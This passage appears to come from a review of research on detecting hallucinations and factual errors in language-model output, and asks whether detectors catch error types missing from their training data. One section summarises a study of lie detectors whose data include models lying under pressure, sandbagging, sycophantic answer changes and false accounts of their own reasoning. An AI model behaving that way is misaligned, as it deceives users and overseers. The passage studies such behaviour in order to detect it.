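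Some of the published AUROC figures may not be true AUROCs. For logistic regression and the random forest, the figure often equals the average recall over the two classes to three or four decimals. This happens if someone calculates AUROC from yes-or-no flags instead of scores, which gives balanced accuracy. The sparse-autoencoder detector's results fit this explanation. In all six moves between RAGTruth's tasks its recall was 1.000, and in five of them its AUROC was exactly 0.5000, which is the balanced accuracy of any detector that flags everything. A badly placed cut-off could therefore explain part of the collapse. When SAPLMA moved from questions to business descriptions, it also flagged every response, but its scores still ranked them somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.593. Its AUROC of 0.552 on SQuAD does suggest that the ranking was poor there as well.

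The probes' failure to carry over between tasks within RAGTruth was also less complete than the paper's summary suggests. With Llama-2 7B, SAPLMA trained on summaries scored 0.653 on descriptions. With Llama-3 8B, a random forest trained on descriptions scored 0.634 on questions, and one trained on summaries scored 0.615. These are three of many combinations, so chance may have raised their scores. Scores also had little room to drop, since logistic regression trained on a single task with Llama-2 7B scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on that task.

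The move from RAGTruth to SQuAD changed the labeling method as well as the task. People marked unsupported content in RAGTruth's long responses, while Llama-3 70B labeled SQuAD answers by comparing each one with a reference. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that detectors pick up cues specific to a task or dataset. The results fit that conclusion, but the change in labeling could also have lowered accuracy.

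### Probes for invented entities

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, obtained much better results with the same kind of linear probe, trained to find the exact words that were wrong. Five models wrote long answers on law, medicine, history and other subjects, including biographies and texts full of citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out entities such as names, dates and references, and searched the web to check them. An entity counted as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or couldn't confirm it. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a test on text with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

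The probe gives every token i a probability pᵢ of belonging to a hallucinated entity, and training minimises

(1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

BCE is the logistic loss for labels of 0 and 1. The first sum runs over all tokens and gives those inside entities ten times the weight of others. The second sum runs over whole entities s and uses only the highest score in each. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so it makes sense to require one high score rather than four. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, gradually shifting the emphasis from tokens to entities.

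The final training set had about 25,000 responses and included short TriviaQA answers. The table gives AUROC scores for the linear probes and for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning and needs no labelled errors.

| Test data | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic entropy, 8B | Probe, Llama-3.3-70B | Semantic entropy, 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongFact, long answers as in training | 0.854 | 0.719 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
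| HealthBench, medical answers | 0.856 | 0.654 | 0.873 | 0.604 |
| TriviaQA, short answers as in training | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.948 | 0.810 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

HealthBench and MATH weren't in the training data. The training prompts already included medical topics, which makes the lack of any drop on HealthBench less surprising. MATH differs much more from the training data. Its solutions contain few names or dates to invent, and wrong answers usually come from faulty reasoning or calculation errors. The probes had no labelled examples of these errors, so MATH is the closest this group of studies comes to testing an unseen error type.

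Solution length could account for part of the probes' success. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest token score, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a high score by accident. Harder problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. With the same scoring rule, perplexity, a simple measure of how unexpected each token was, reached 0.714 and 0.780 on MATH. A baseline that used only length would show how much of the probes' success length explains.

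The paper also reports good transfer between generators. A detector attached to one model and tested on another model's text typically came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of its score on its own model's text. In addition to linear probes, the researchers trained small additions to the model's weights, known as LoRA adapters. The prompts and labelling stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether the detectors carry over to new tasks. It agrees with Rathmayr and colleagues' result for left-out generators, and it doesn't contradict Azizian and colleagues, who changed the task.

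### Why the results on mathematics differ

The findings conflict on mathematics, where Azizian and colleagues' probes failed to transfer and Obeso and colleagues' succeeded. Different baselines may explain part of the conflict. Azizian and colleagues compared a transferred probe with one trained on the target dataset. Obeso and colleagues compared theirs with methods such as semantic entropy and didn't train a probe on MATH. If such a probe scored 0.95, their transferred probe's 0.845 would be a sizeable loss by Azizian and colleagues' standard.

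Finer labels are another possible explanation. A probe trained on one verdict per answer, taken at the last token, can use anything that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Question difficulty helps much less when the probe has to score one name as wrong and the next as right within the same answer. Goyal and Durrett's text detectors also did better when trained on highlighted words than on a single verdict per summary, although that test used familiar data.

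A comparison by Obeso and colleagues suggests that labeling specific words isn't enough to make a probe carry over to new tasks. They trained some probes only on short TriviaQA answers, with the answer marked as the entity. On long answers, these probes scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the gap was under 0.05. Both groups had labels for specific words, so the difference must come from the texts. Long answers on many subjects contain several kinds of entity and mix true statements with false ones. The short answers were also unusually clear-cut, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

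Variety in the training data is therefore a plausible explanation, but it has to be the right kind of variety. Azizian and colleagues' probes were trained on six datasets and still did badly on the seventh, but every training example was a single answer with a single label. Neither paper reports training probes on the same texts with both kinds of label and then testing them on mathematics, so the separate effects of labels and variety remain unknown.

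The definition of an error probably matters as well. When a model invents a citation or fails a calculation, it lacks the right answer and may be uncertain, so a probe that detects uncertainty would work on both kinds of error. Consistent with this, semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty and is not trained on errors, slightly outscored the probe on MATH for the smaller model. But Azizian and colleagues' probes for factual questions did not transfer to word problems, so either uncertainty is not the whole explanation or those probes had learned something more specific.

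RAGTruth's labels are less closely tied to uncertainty, because they can count a true but unsupported detail as an error even if the model was confident of it. A probe trained on these labels would be less likely to learn to detect uncertainty. This could help explain why Dubanowska and colleagues' RAGTruth probes did badly on SQuAD. However, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, also trained on RAGTruth, did well on HaluEval's question answering.

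It is less clear whether merged events count as an unseen type of error. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reliably cover relational errors, which connect real things in a false way, as merged events do. Their annotator sometimes marked a whole phrase rather than a single entity, so the training data contained some relational errors. The probes scored about equally well on names, dates, organisations and other common categories of entity, but those results don't include a separate score for relational errors.

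## What happens when a whole error type is missing from training?

The most direct way to see how well a detector catches an unseen error type is to leave that type out of its training data and then test the detector on it. Researchers compare this detector with one trained on every type and one with no training on labelled errors.

Let s_all be the score on the missing type after training on all types, s_out the score after training without it, and s₀ the score with no training. The missing labels cost s_all − s_out. The share of the benefit that carries over from the other types is

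(s_out − s₀) / (s_all − s₀)

Suppose balanced accuracy on merged events is 55% without training, 65% after training on swaps and negations, and 80% after training on all three types. Leaving merged events out of training lowers accuracy by 15 points, but the detector still gets 10 of the 25 points that full training adds, or 40%. For a fair comparison, all three detectors should be built on the same model, and the two trained ones should get the same number of examples. Few experiments meet both conditions.

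### Coreference and discourse-link errors

Some error types are missing from training data because they are hard to make artificially. Luo, Fan and colleagues identify two such types in *On the Intractability to Synthesize Factual Inconsistencies in Summarization*. One is the coreference error, in which a pronoun points to the wrong person. In one article, a Mr Katter said the government expected a Mr Gordon to quit after being accused of domestic violence. The summary read, "Mr Katter said he would quit after he was accused of domestic violence." FactCC's pronoun swaps don't produce this mistake, because "he" is the right pronoun and the error comes from leaving out Gordon's name.

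A discourse-link error joins statements that are separate in the source, like the merged events in the council example. In another example, an article listed the top weight of goldfish as 2 kg and of koi carp as 8 kg, but the summary listed 8 kg for goldfish. In both examples, nearly every phrase of the summary comes from the article.

Luo and colleagues examined two detectors, SummaC-Conv and MFMA, that had probably never trained on such errors. MFMA's developers hide names and noun phrases in a correct summary and have a model guess what belongs there. The researchers inferred that such errors were missing from how each detector's training data is made. They did not count errors in the data, so it may contain a few examples.

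They then built FactFT by fine-tuning a larger entailment model on about 2,900 real summaries with human labels. The table gives the percentage of errors each detector missed in the FRANK test set.

| Error type | SummaC-Conv | MFMA | FactFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coreference | 67.9 | 67.9 | 51.9 |
| Discourse link | 57.1 | 66.7 | 47.6 |
| Grammar | 31.6 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Entity | 23.4 | 20.6 | 7.8 |
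| Predicate | 18.1 | 21.9 | 6.7 |
| Circumstance (time, place) | 15.5 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| Not in the article | 2.4 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Other | 75.0 | 87.5 | 62.5 |

FactFT, which trained on real errors, missed a smaller share of coreference errors than the better of the two older detectors (down 16 points, or about a quarter) and a smaller share of discourse-link errors (down 9.5 points, or about a sixth). But it also improved on types the older detectors had trained on. It missed 7.8% of entity errors, compared with 20.6% for MFMA, a reduction of more than 60%. If the older detectors' main problem had been a lack of training examples, we would expect the two types they hadn't trained on to improve the most. Those types may be harder to detect, or the 2,900 summaries may contain too few of them.

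The discourse-link figures are also fragile because they may be based on only 21 errors. They match 12, 14 and 10 misses out of 21, although the total could also be a multiple of 21. If there were only 21 errors, the improvement over SummaC-Conv is two summaries.

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can miss 68% of the errors of one type and still do much better than chance. Luo and colleagues describe the older detectors as worse than random guessing on these two types because they missed more than half of the errors, but the miss rate alone doesn't show that.

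The before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret because the underlying model also changed. To test the effect of the training data, Luo and colleagues trained FactFT's model on FactCC's artificial errors alone. Its balanced accuracy on FRANK was 78.2%, compared with 87.1% when trained on real summaries, so the training data made a difference on FRANK. Averaged over all six test sets, the difference was only 1.4 points. Luo and colleagues do not break down its results by error type, and real summaries differ from FactCC's sentences in much more than their error types.

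### Writing the missing types to order

Language models can now generate types of error that the older rules could not. *InFi-Check* (2026) constructs six types, some at the discourse level, and trains its detector on all six. According to the paper, rare or new patterns may fall outside these types, but there are probably few of them.

A model asked to produce a particular type of error doesn't always succeed. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of financial question answering, a model tried 454 times to produce each of nine types of error. A separate check confirmed 357 real errors for the entity type but only 301 for another type. Counting attempts rather than confirmed errors therefore overstates how well the data cover the difficult types.

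Detectors may also not learn what they need from artificial errors. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) used ChatGPT to create equal numbers of entity, predicate, circumstance and coreference errors in a dialogue dataset, though many attempts needed heavy editing by hand. A probe trained on this data reached an F1 score of 0.83 on natural errors, meaning those a model had made by itself. A probe trained on a similar number of examples with natural errors reached 0.94, and flagging at random, at the best possible rate, gave 0.79. The artificial training set included coreference errors, so having the right label in the data wasn't enough. One reason could be that the researchers altered the source and left the human-written reply alone, so the probe never trained on the activations of a reply that a model had got wrong.

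### Leaving out one type at a time

A literature search in October 2026 found only one study of factual errors that removed each error type from the training data in turn, retrained the detector and reported its score on the missing type. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 correct replies from each of three dialogue datasets. They then had six language models write three kinds of bad reply to the same dialogues: some with a wrong entity, some nonsensical and some irrelevant. They trained each detector, a version of the small text encoder RoBERTa, on one language model's replies. For comparison, they prompted the six language models to judge their own bad replies without training them for the task.

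The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the six models.

| Dataset | Type tested | Prompted models | Trained on all types | Trained without this type |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenDialKG | Wrong entity | 0.670 | 0.858 | 0.451 |
| OpenDialKG | Nonsensical | 0.587 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| OpenDialKG | Irrelevant | 0.551 | 0.947 | 0.931 |
| ReDial | Wrong entity | 0.615 | 0.849 | 0.719 |
| ReDial | Nonsensical | 0.581 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
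| ReDial | Irrelevant | 0.532 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| SalesBot | Wrong entity | 0.616 | 0.932 | 0.751 |
| SalesBot | Nonsensical | 0.559 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| SalesBot | Irrelevant | 0.505 | 0.987 | 0.977 |

When an error type was missing from training, F1 on that type fell by between 0.13 and 0.41 for wrong entities but only slightly for nonsensical and irrelevant replies. Xie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gap on unseen types is small. The likely reason for the difference is that nonsensical and irrelevant replies resemble each other. Neither follows from the conversation, so a detector trained on one has learned from examples much like the other. A reply with a wrong name still fits the conversation and changes only one detail.

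Wrong entities are also the only one of the three types that clearly counts as a factual error. In the paper's example, a user asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". The irrelevant reply is that 3x means three times in mathematics, which is true. The nonsensical reply is the correct reply with its last few words missing. So the detectors that did badly on wrong entities may have trained on hardly any factual errors, which would make this a harsher test than training on swapped dates and testing on merged events.

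It helps to translate F1 into recall. On a test with equally many errors and correct replies,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + a)

where r is recall and a is the false-alarm rate. If a was 5%, the drop from 0.858 to 0.451 on OpenDialKG means that recall fell from about 79% to about 31%. A detector that flags everything has r = a = 1 and scores 0.667. The prompted models' 0.670 therefore doesn't show that they were better than the held-out detectors at telling wrong entities from correct replies. They may just have flagged more. (The tests for each type do seem to have been balanced, because one group of detectors elsewhere in the paper scores exactly 0.667 on every type.)

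Results also vary widely around the averages. On OpenDialKG, leaving wrong entities out of training cut F1 on those errors from 0.907 to 0.181 when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, but only from 0.819 to 0.709 when Mixtral-Large did. On ReDial, F1 for a detector of Claude 3 Sonnet's errors rose from 0.533 to 0.731 when wrong entities were missing from its training data. It's hard to see why less relevant training would help, so individual training runs were probably unstable. Unless the researchers replaced the missing examples, removing a type also shrinks the training set by a quarter and raises the share of correct replies from 25% to 33%, which would tend to make a detector flag fewer replies.

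Other experiments come close to this design. Goyal and Durrett's dependency-arc detector caught about three quarters of unsupported additions before it had trained on any. The probe in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* was also tested on unseen error types, though all of them were errors in citation fields.

*Falsesum* (2022) keeps the amount of training data fixed at 100,000 artificial examples. Its detector, a RoBERTa model also trained on the entailment collection MNLI, averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks of news summaries. It scored 72.0% when extrinsic errors were left out of training and 69.1% when intrinsic errors were left out. Training on MNLI alone gave 51.4%, so the version without intrinsic errors kept nearly 80% of the benefit of the artificial examples. This result is more encouraging than Xie and colleagues', but the benchmarks mix both categories, so good results on extrinsic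 errors could partly hide a severe loss on intrinsic ones. The training categories were also not cleanly separated, since a manual check found that only 65% of the errors meant to be extrinsic were of that type.

*PARALLAX* (2026) reverses the design by training each probe on a single type of artificial error. On TruthfulQA, these probes scored between 0.651 and 0.672, while a probe trained on all four types scored 0.710. On RAGTruth, the single-type probes scored between 0.529 and 0.543, and the probe trained on all four scored 0.571. Training on entity swaps gave the best single-type result on both datasets, by a narrow margin. Since even the probe trained on all four types did poorly on RAGTruth, something besides missing types must have limited the scores.

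### Lies as a related case

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false. Many factual errors are not lies, because a generator that invents the price of a bridge may have no information about the real price. Lie detection is still relevant here because it has a held-out experiment with many more types.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight model families in 12 settings. In a typical setting, they asked a model a neutral question to record what it believed, then asked again under pressure, for example by telling it to protect a client's reputation. If the second answer contradicted the recorded belief, they gave GPT-5 all the background information and had it decide whether the answer was a lie. Other settings covered sandbagging (pretending to be less capable), sycophancy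 (changing an answer to agree with the user) and false accounts of how the model reached an answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Google's open Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer yes or no to a question such as "Did you lie?". Each round used about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. The researchers trained the models on half the lie types and tested them on the rest.

The detector's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the held-out types, however long training went on. If the untrained model had also scored 0.60 on the held-out types, between 29% and 43% of the improvement would have carried over. But Hopkins and colleagues say the detector barely beat the prompted baseline on new types, which suggests that the starting score was higher than 0.60 and that less of the improvement carried over.

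Combining datasets didn't help detectors catch error types missing from training. Detectors trained on a single type, or on half of the types, failed on the rest. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples and was limited to the types used in training.

The prompted baselines depended heavily on model size. Without fine-tuning, Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the lie and the wording of the prompt, while the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99. Models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. Larger prompted models often beat the fine-tuned detectors, but Qwen's near-perfect score needs some caution. The labels came from GPT-5, also a prompted model, so part of the agreement may reflect the two models using similar criteria for what counts as a lie. In one setting, the model was instructed to lie,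 which makes detection trivial for any judge that can read the instructions.

Transfer was best between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. One trained on cases where the model denied it could draw with text characters worked on chess sandbagging, where the model also understates its ability. Most detectors trained on other types of lie barely detected sandbagging, and training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did, as one would expect from shortcut learning.

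Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure:

- The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, examples taught models that a star marks the right option. A model that followed a misplaced star and then gave a scientific reason may not have been hiding anything, because the part of its processing that wrote the reason may have had no information about the star's influence. Training can't teach a model to report a fact it cannot reach.
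- Some labelled lies may be reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may switch to the user's view because of the wording, with no intention to mislead. A detector trained on such cases learns what agreement looks like.
- The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer may hold different beliefs for as long as it plays the part. The "lie" is then a change of role, and a detector that learns to spot changes of role has learned the wrong thing.

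The first explanation applies to detectors that share the generator's weights and judge their own answers. It wouldn't explain why a text classifier that compares a summary with its source would fail. The other two explanations concern the difficulty of deciding what counts as a lie, which doesn't arise for factual errors because their definition doesn't involve belief or intent.

All three are hard to test because the labels are uncertain. When GPT-5 reviewed the original automatic labels, it changed about 25% of them overall and 46% for one kind of sycophancy. The researchers compared GPT-5's labels with a human's on about ten examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%.

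Random mistakes in the labels can't explain the gap between trained and held-out types. If a share ε of the labels in a balanced test is wrong at random, even a perfect detector has an expected AUROC of 1 − ε. A score of 0.95 on the trained types therefore means that at most about 5% of their labels are wrong at random. Inconsistent labelling is a more serious possibility. If "lie" means agreement with the user in one setting and a change of role in another, a detector can fit each setting very well and still learn nothing that transfers to the other.

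Hopkins and colleagues report that detectors also failed to generalise across the types of lie in an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, published by Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025. One suspected cause of such failures was that the detectors had been trained on lies the model would not have told by itself. Hopkins and colleagues designed their experiment to remove that cause by using each model's own lies. The detectors still failed, so unnatural training lies are not the whole explanation.

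### What else goes missing with a type

Removing an error type from training also removes everything else that comes with its examples. A chess-sandbagging example contains a board position and a warning about ratings, whereas a factual lie may be a press officer's answer about a product recall. If sandbagging is left out, the training data may contain no chess positions, and the detector may fail on sandbagging for that reason. The data also lacks truthful answers from the same setting, so the detector may raise false alarms on honest chess answers.

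Comparing the result with a detector trained on all types doesn't remove this problem, because the extra examples expose the detector to their topic and format as well as the error. Suppose all the training examples of merged events came from football reports. Including them would improve detection of merged events in other football reports, but part of the improvement would come from familiarity with football.

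Xie and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of a missing error type much better. The bad replies of every type answer the same dialogues, follow the same style guidelines and are compared with the same correct replies, so the drop in performance on wrong entities can't come from a new topic or task. The detectors did well on wrong entities when they were trained on labelled examples of them, so this type is learnable and the missing labels mattered. We can't conclude the same about coreference errors, because FactFT still missed about half of them after training on real summaries.

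Even in a clean experiment, the effect of removing one error type depends on how similar it is to the types that remain. The same detectors performed almost as well when irrelevant replies were left out of training, because nonsensical replies were still included. If Xie and colleagues had treated these two as a single type and removed both, performance might have dropped much more.

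## Does broader training close the gap?

Xie and colleagues' detectors caught wrong entities much better after training on them, so an obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of error. Developers have tried three approaches. Some add labelled error types to the training data. Others ignore error types and train the detector to judge whether one text supports another, using examples from many tasks. Still others change the procedure so that the detector relies on a signal that looks similar in every domain.

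Overall recall depends on the mix of error types in the test, so broader training may raise it only by making more of the test errors familiar. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself mean that the detector has become better at catching unseen types.

### Adding labelled error types

Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, combined ten labelled datasets of summaries into a training set of about 16,000 examples. The datasets used different error categories, so the researchers converted them to five: entity errors, predicate errors (a wrong action or relation), circumstance errors (a wrong time or place), coreference errors and addition errors (content with no basis in the source). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer two kinds of question about a summary, whether it was correct and which error types from a list it contained. They trained a second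 version on the same data plus 100,000 artificial examples, half from *Falsesum* and half from DocNLI, a collection of document-level entailment examples.

The researchers tested on four other datasets, but the training data covered all five error types and the same domains as the test sets. The untrained model had an average balanced accuracy of 62.4%. Training on verdicts alone raised this to 73.4%, adding questions about error types raised it to 73.9%, and adding the artificial examples raised it to 75.4%, the same as a prompted GPT-4o. The questions about error types added half a point on average, but they raised accuracy by 3.5 points on dialogue summaries and lowered it by 5.1 points on one set of XSum summaries.

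The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for each error type in the dialogue summaries. Its first row shows the best score from four prompted models for each type.

| Detector | Entity | Predicate | Circumstance | Coreference | Addition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best prompted model | 60.4 | 34.4 | 28.2 | 21.9 | 46.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 32.7 | 34.2 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on the ten datasets | 61.1 | 37.1 | 25.3 | 28.9 | 21.9 |
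| The same, with artificial examples added | 62.6 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 26.3 | 31.0 |

The model trained on the ten datasets beat the best prompted model on three types of error, though only narrowly on entity errors. It did much worse on addition errors than the same model before training. The artificial examples recovered some of that loss but lowered performance on predicate errors by eight points. Overall, they raised average accuracy but lowered F1 on three of the five types.

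These scores measure whether a model identified the right type of error, which is harder than detecting that there is an error. The model trained on the ten datasets identified at least one correct type for 85% of the faulty summaries, but gave exactly the right set for only 16%. It may therefore have detected many addition errors but labelled them as another type. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result on additions to differences in annotation standards. Their conversion rules may also have contributed, because an invented name from some datasets counted as both an entity error and an addition error.

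Training on a broad range of error categories also didn't make the *Falsesum* detector reliable on later text. Xu and colleagues list its balanced accuracy on AggreFact's summaries by BART-era models as 50.5% for CNN/DailyMail and 54.7% for XSum.

### Training on the relation of support

AlignScore, from 2023, relies on quantity. Its developers converted examples from several language tasks into a common entailment format and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 4.7 million of them. *MiniCheck* uses far fewer examples but makes them harder. Its main innovation is to change the document and leave the claim alone. One of its two recipes has these steps:

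1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts, such as "the council approved the bridge in March".
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. These might be "The council approved the bridge at its spring meeting" and "The spring meeting was in March".
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences in its own words. The claim and this document form a supported example.
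4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a further check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information doesn't imply the fact, the claim and the new document form an unsupported example.
5. GPT-4's documents are then paired with shorter claims made from some of the facts. A shorter claim counts as unsupported only if it includes the fact that lost its support.

The same claim appears with both labels, so a detector can't succeed by looking for suspicious words in the claim. Rule A, which flags new names, numbers and negations, would also fail on some pairs. It would flag the claim if "March" were removed from the document, but not if the sentence about the council's approval were removed.

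The other recipe starts with real documents, removes sentences one at a time and checks which facts in a summary still have support. Together the two recipes produced 14,000 examples. *MiniCheck* combined these with 21,000 difficult examples from ANLI, a human-written entailment collection, to train its best model, a version of Flan-T5.

Flan-T5 averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on the ten LLM-AggreFact datasets after training on the 35,000 mixed examples, compared with 61.4% after training on all 163,000 ANLI examples. A prompted GPT-4 scored 75.3%. The training set contained no labelled examples from the ten datasets, and the developers did not tune thresholds on them.

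The gains varied by dataset, however. Further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples raised AlignScore's accuracy by 11.3 points on CNN/DailyMail summaries and by 7.8 points on ClaimVerify, a set of answers from search engines. Accuracy rose by less than four points on four other datasets and fell by up to one point on the remaining four. The main results are given by dataset, not by error type, so we can't tell which errors the detector learned to catch.

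In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) compared such synthetic examples with real model output by counting the connected facts needed to verify each supported claim. For example, "the council approved a bridge designed by a local firm" needs two facts, one linking the council to the bridge and one linking the bridge to the firm. Only 29% of the supported claims from *MiniCheck*'s second recipe needed more than one fact, compared with 49% to 57% of those in RAGTruth, depending on the task.

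To fill this gap, they had GPT-4o extract the links between entities in a document, and a program selected chains of three or four links. GPT-4o wrote a claim that used the whole chain, then removed one randomly chosen link from the document. This left the claim unsupported, although the document could still contain every name in the claim. Such an error is much closer to a merged event than a swapped date is. The removal determines the label, so no model has to judge the finished example, but the label will be wrong if the document still states the link elsewhere.

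Lei and colleagues added about 2,000 of these examples, and about 14,600 made from question-answering datasets, to *MiniCheck*'s training data. They report that their model, which has under a billion parameters, scored higher on average than GPT-4o on an 11-dataset version of LLM-AggreFact. But they tuned the threshold for each dataset on validation data, and they had used claims from RAGTruth, one of the 11 datasets, to guide the design of the training data. The reported advantage is therefore partly on datasets they had already examined.

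### Measuring instability instead of error

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, take a different approach with a method called SpikeScore. It is based on the idea that a model is more likely to contradict itself in a follow-up conversation if its first answer was wrong. In one example, a model asked to divide 14 cookies equally between two guests answered five each, later corrected this to seven, and then returned to five.

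A script continues the conversation for 20 turns, including the first answer. Early prompts are as mild as "Great! Continue." and later ones are more demanding. After each reply, a SAPLMA probe trained on a single dataset produces a score S between 0 and 1 for how likely the reply is to be wrong. The first answer's SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in this sequence:

SpikeScore = maxₖ |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

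If the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the largest value is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2. A steady rise through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0. Adding a constant to every score or replacing each S with 1 − S doesn't change the result. SpikeScore can therefore work on a new domain even if the probe rates all replies as too suspicious, or rates correct replies as more suspicious than wrong ones. But a model that confidently repeats the same mistake may produce no spike.

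Deng and colleagues trained detectors on each of six datasets in turn and tested them on the other five. The datasets covered general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing them with references. The table gives AUROC averaged over these tests. PRISM and ICR Probe are earlier methods designed to work across domains.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
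|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAPLMA alone | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| Best detector without training | 0.650 | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.694 |
| PRISM | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

SpikeScore greatly improves on the probe it uses, but its lead over ICR Probe ranges from 0.001 to 0.044. Some of its results are also well below its averages. After training on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, SpikeScore with Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.858 on the other five datasets. In separate robustness tests with the same model and training dataset, it scored only 0.729 to 0.742 on mathematics. If the settings were otherwise the same, its average on the other four datasets would be about 0.89.

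The researchers also derive a lower bound on the probability that a wrong answer has a higher SpikeScore than a correct one:

P ≥ (δ − 1)² / [(r² + 1)c² + (δ − 1)²]

Here δ is the average SpikeScore of wrong answers divided by that of correct answers, and r is the same ratio for their standard deviations. The constant c is the standard deviation for correct answers divided by their average. With δ = 2, r = 2.5 and c = 0.2, the bound is 0.775. Deng and colleagues chose these values from measurements on their test datasets, so the result isn't guaranteed to hold for new kinds of error. If wrong answers of a new type cause no more instability than correct ones, δ is 1 and the bound is zero.

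Labelled errors contribute little to SpikeScore's success. With a "reasoning score" that needs no training in place of SAPLMA, it still averaged between 0.716 and 0.760 across the four models, a loss of only 0.03 to 0.05. Most of the transfer therefore seems to come from the conversation. The method needs 19 extra replies for every answer checked, and longer conversations don't help, because the scores for correct answers eventually start to fluctuate too.

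### Leaving out one dataset of reasoning steps

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) tried to find the first wrong step in a model's reasoning. They trained detectors on three of four datasets and tested them on the fourth. Two of the datasets, ProcessBench and PRM800K, contain mathematical solutions with labelled steps. The other two, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, mostly concern factual errors.

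The stronger detector, the "teacher", needs labels showing which steps are correct, even at test time. It averages the hidden states of the correct steps, measures every step relative to that average, and scores steps by how far and how abruptly the states move. The "student" is a network trained on step labels and the teacher's scores. It needs only hidden states at test time, so it is the one people could use in practice. The table gives AUROC for individual steps. "Familiar" means the training data included the dataset.

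| Test dataset | Teacher, familiar | Teacher, left out | Student, familiar | Student, left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProcessBench | 0.910 | 0.592 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| PRM800K | 0.985 | 0.690 | 0.998 | 0.513 |
| HaluEval | 0.940 | 0.867 | 0.884 | 0.583 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.965 | 0.514 |

Alvarez and Baheri say the teacher transfers stably across datasets. Its average score on left-out datasets is about 0.77, but it scored only 0.592 on ProcessBench. Even the high scores partly reflect the labels it receives. For example, if an answer has only one correct step, that step always lies at the centre of the teacher's coordinates, whatever its content, so the teacher can easily recognise it.

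The student averaged only 0.56 on left-out datasets. When PRM800K was left out, the student scored only 0.513 on it, even though the training data included similar mathematical solutions from ProcessBench.

It also scored poorly, between 0.334 and 0.585, when applied to another language model's hidden states. This doesn't contradict Obeso and colleagues' good results across generators, because their detectors kept using one model's hidden states as that model processed text written by another. Alvarez and Baheri's test used hidden states from a different model, and there is no reason for their dimensions to have the same meaning.

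### A general rule, or fewer new errors?

*MiniCheck*'s 13-point gain over ANLI training is the best evidence here that broader training can teach a detector something general about whether a text supports a claim. Its synthetic examples were not based on a list of error types, and the test datasets contained real model errors. But some of the gain may come from practice with whole documents, since Lei and colleagues note that ordinary entailment data are poorly suited to document-level reasoning. That practice could improve a detector without making it better at catching unfamiliar types of error.

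Other results are easier to explain by familiarity. Xu and colleagues trained on every error type they tested. *ThinknCheck* (2026) goes further and fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter model on 24,100 examples from LLM-AggreFact's own development set, so a good score on the benchmark's test set would show how well the model handles familiar datasets. The developers also excluded the examples, about 21% of the set, whose human labels differed from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, so the training data would contain fewer of the cases that GPT-4o-mini found difficult.

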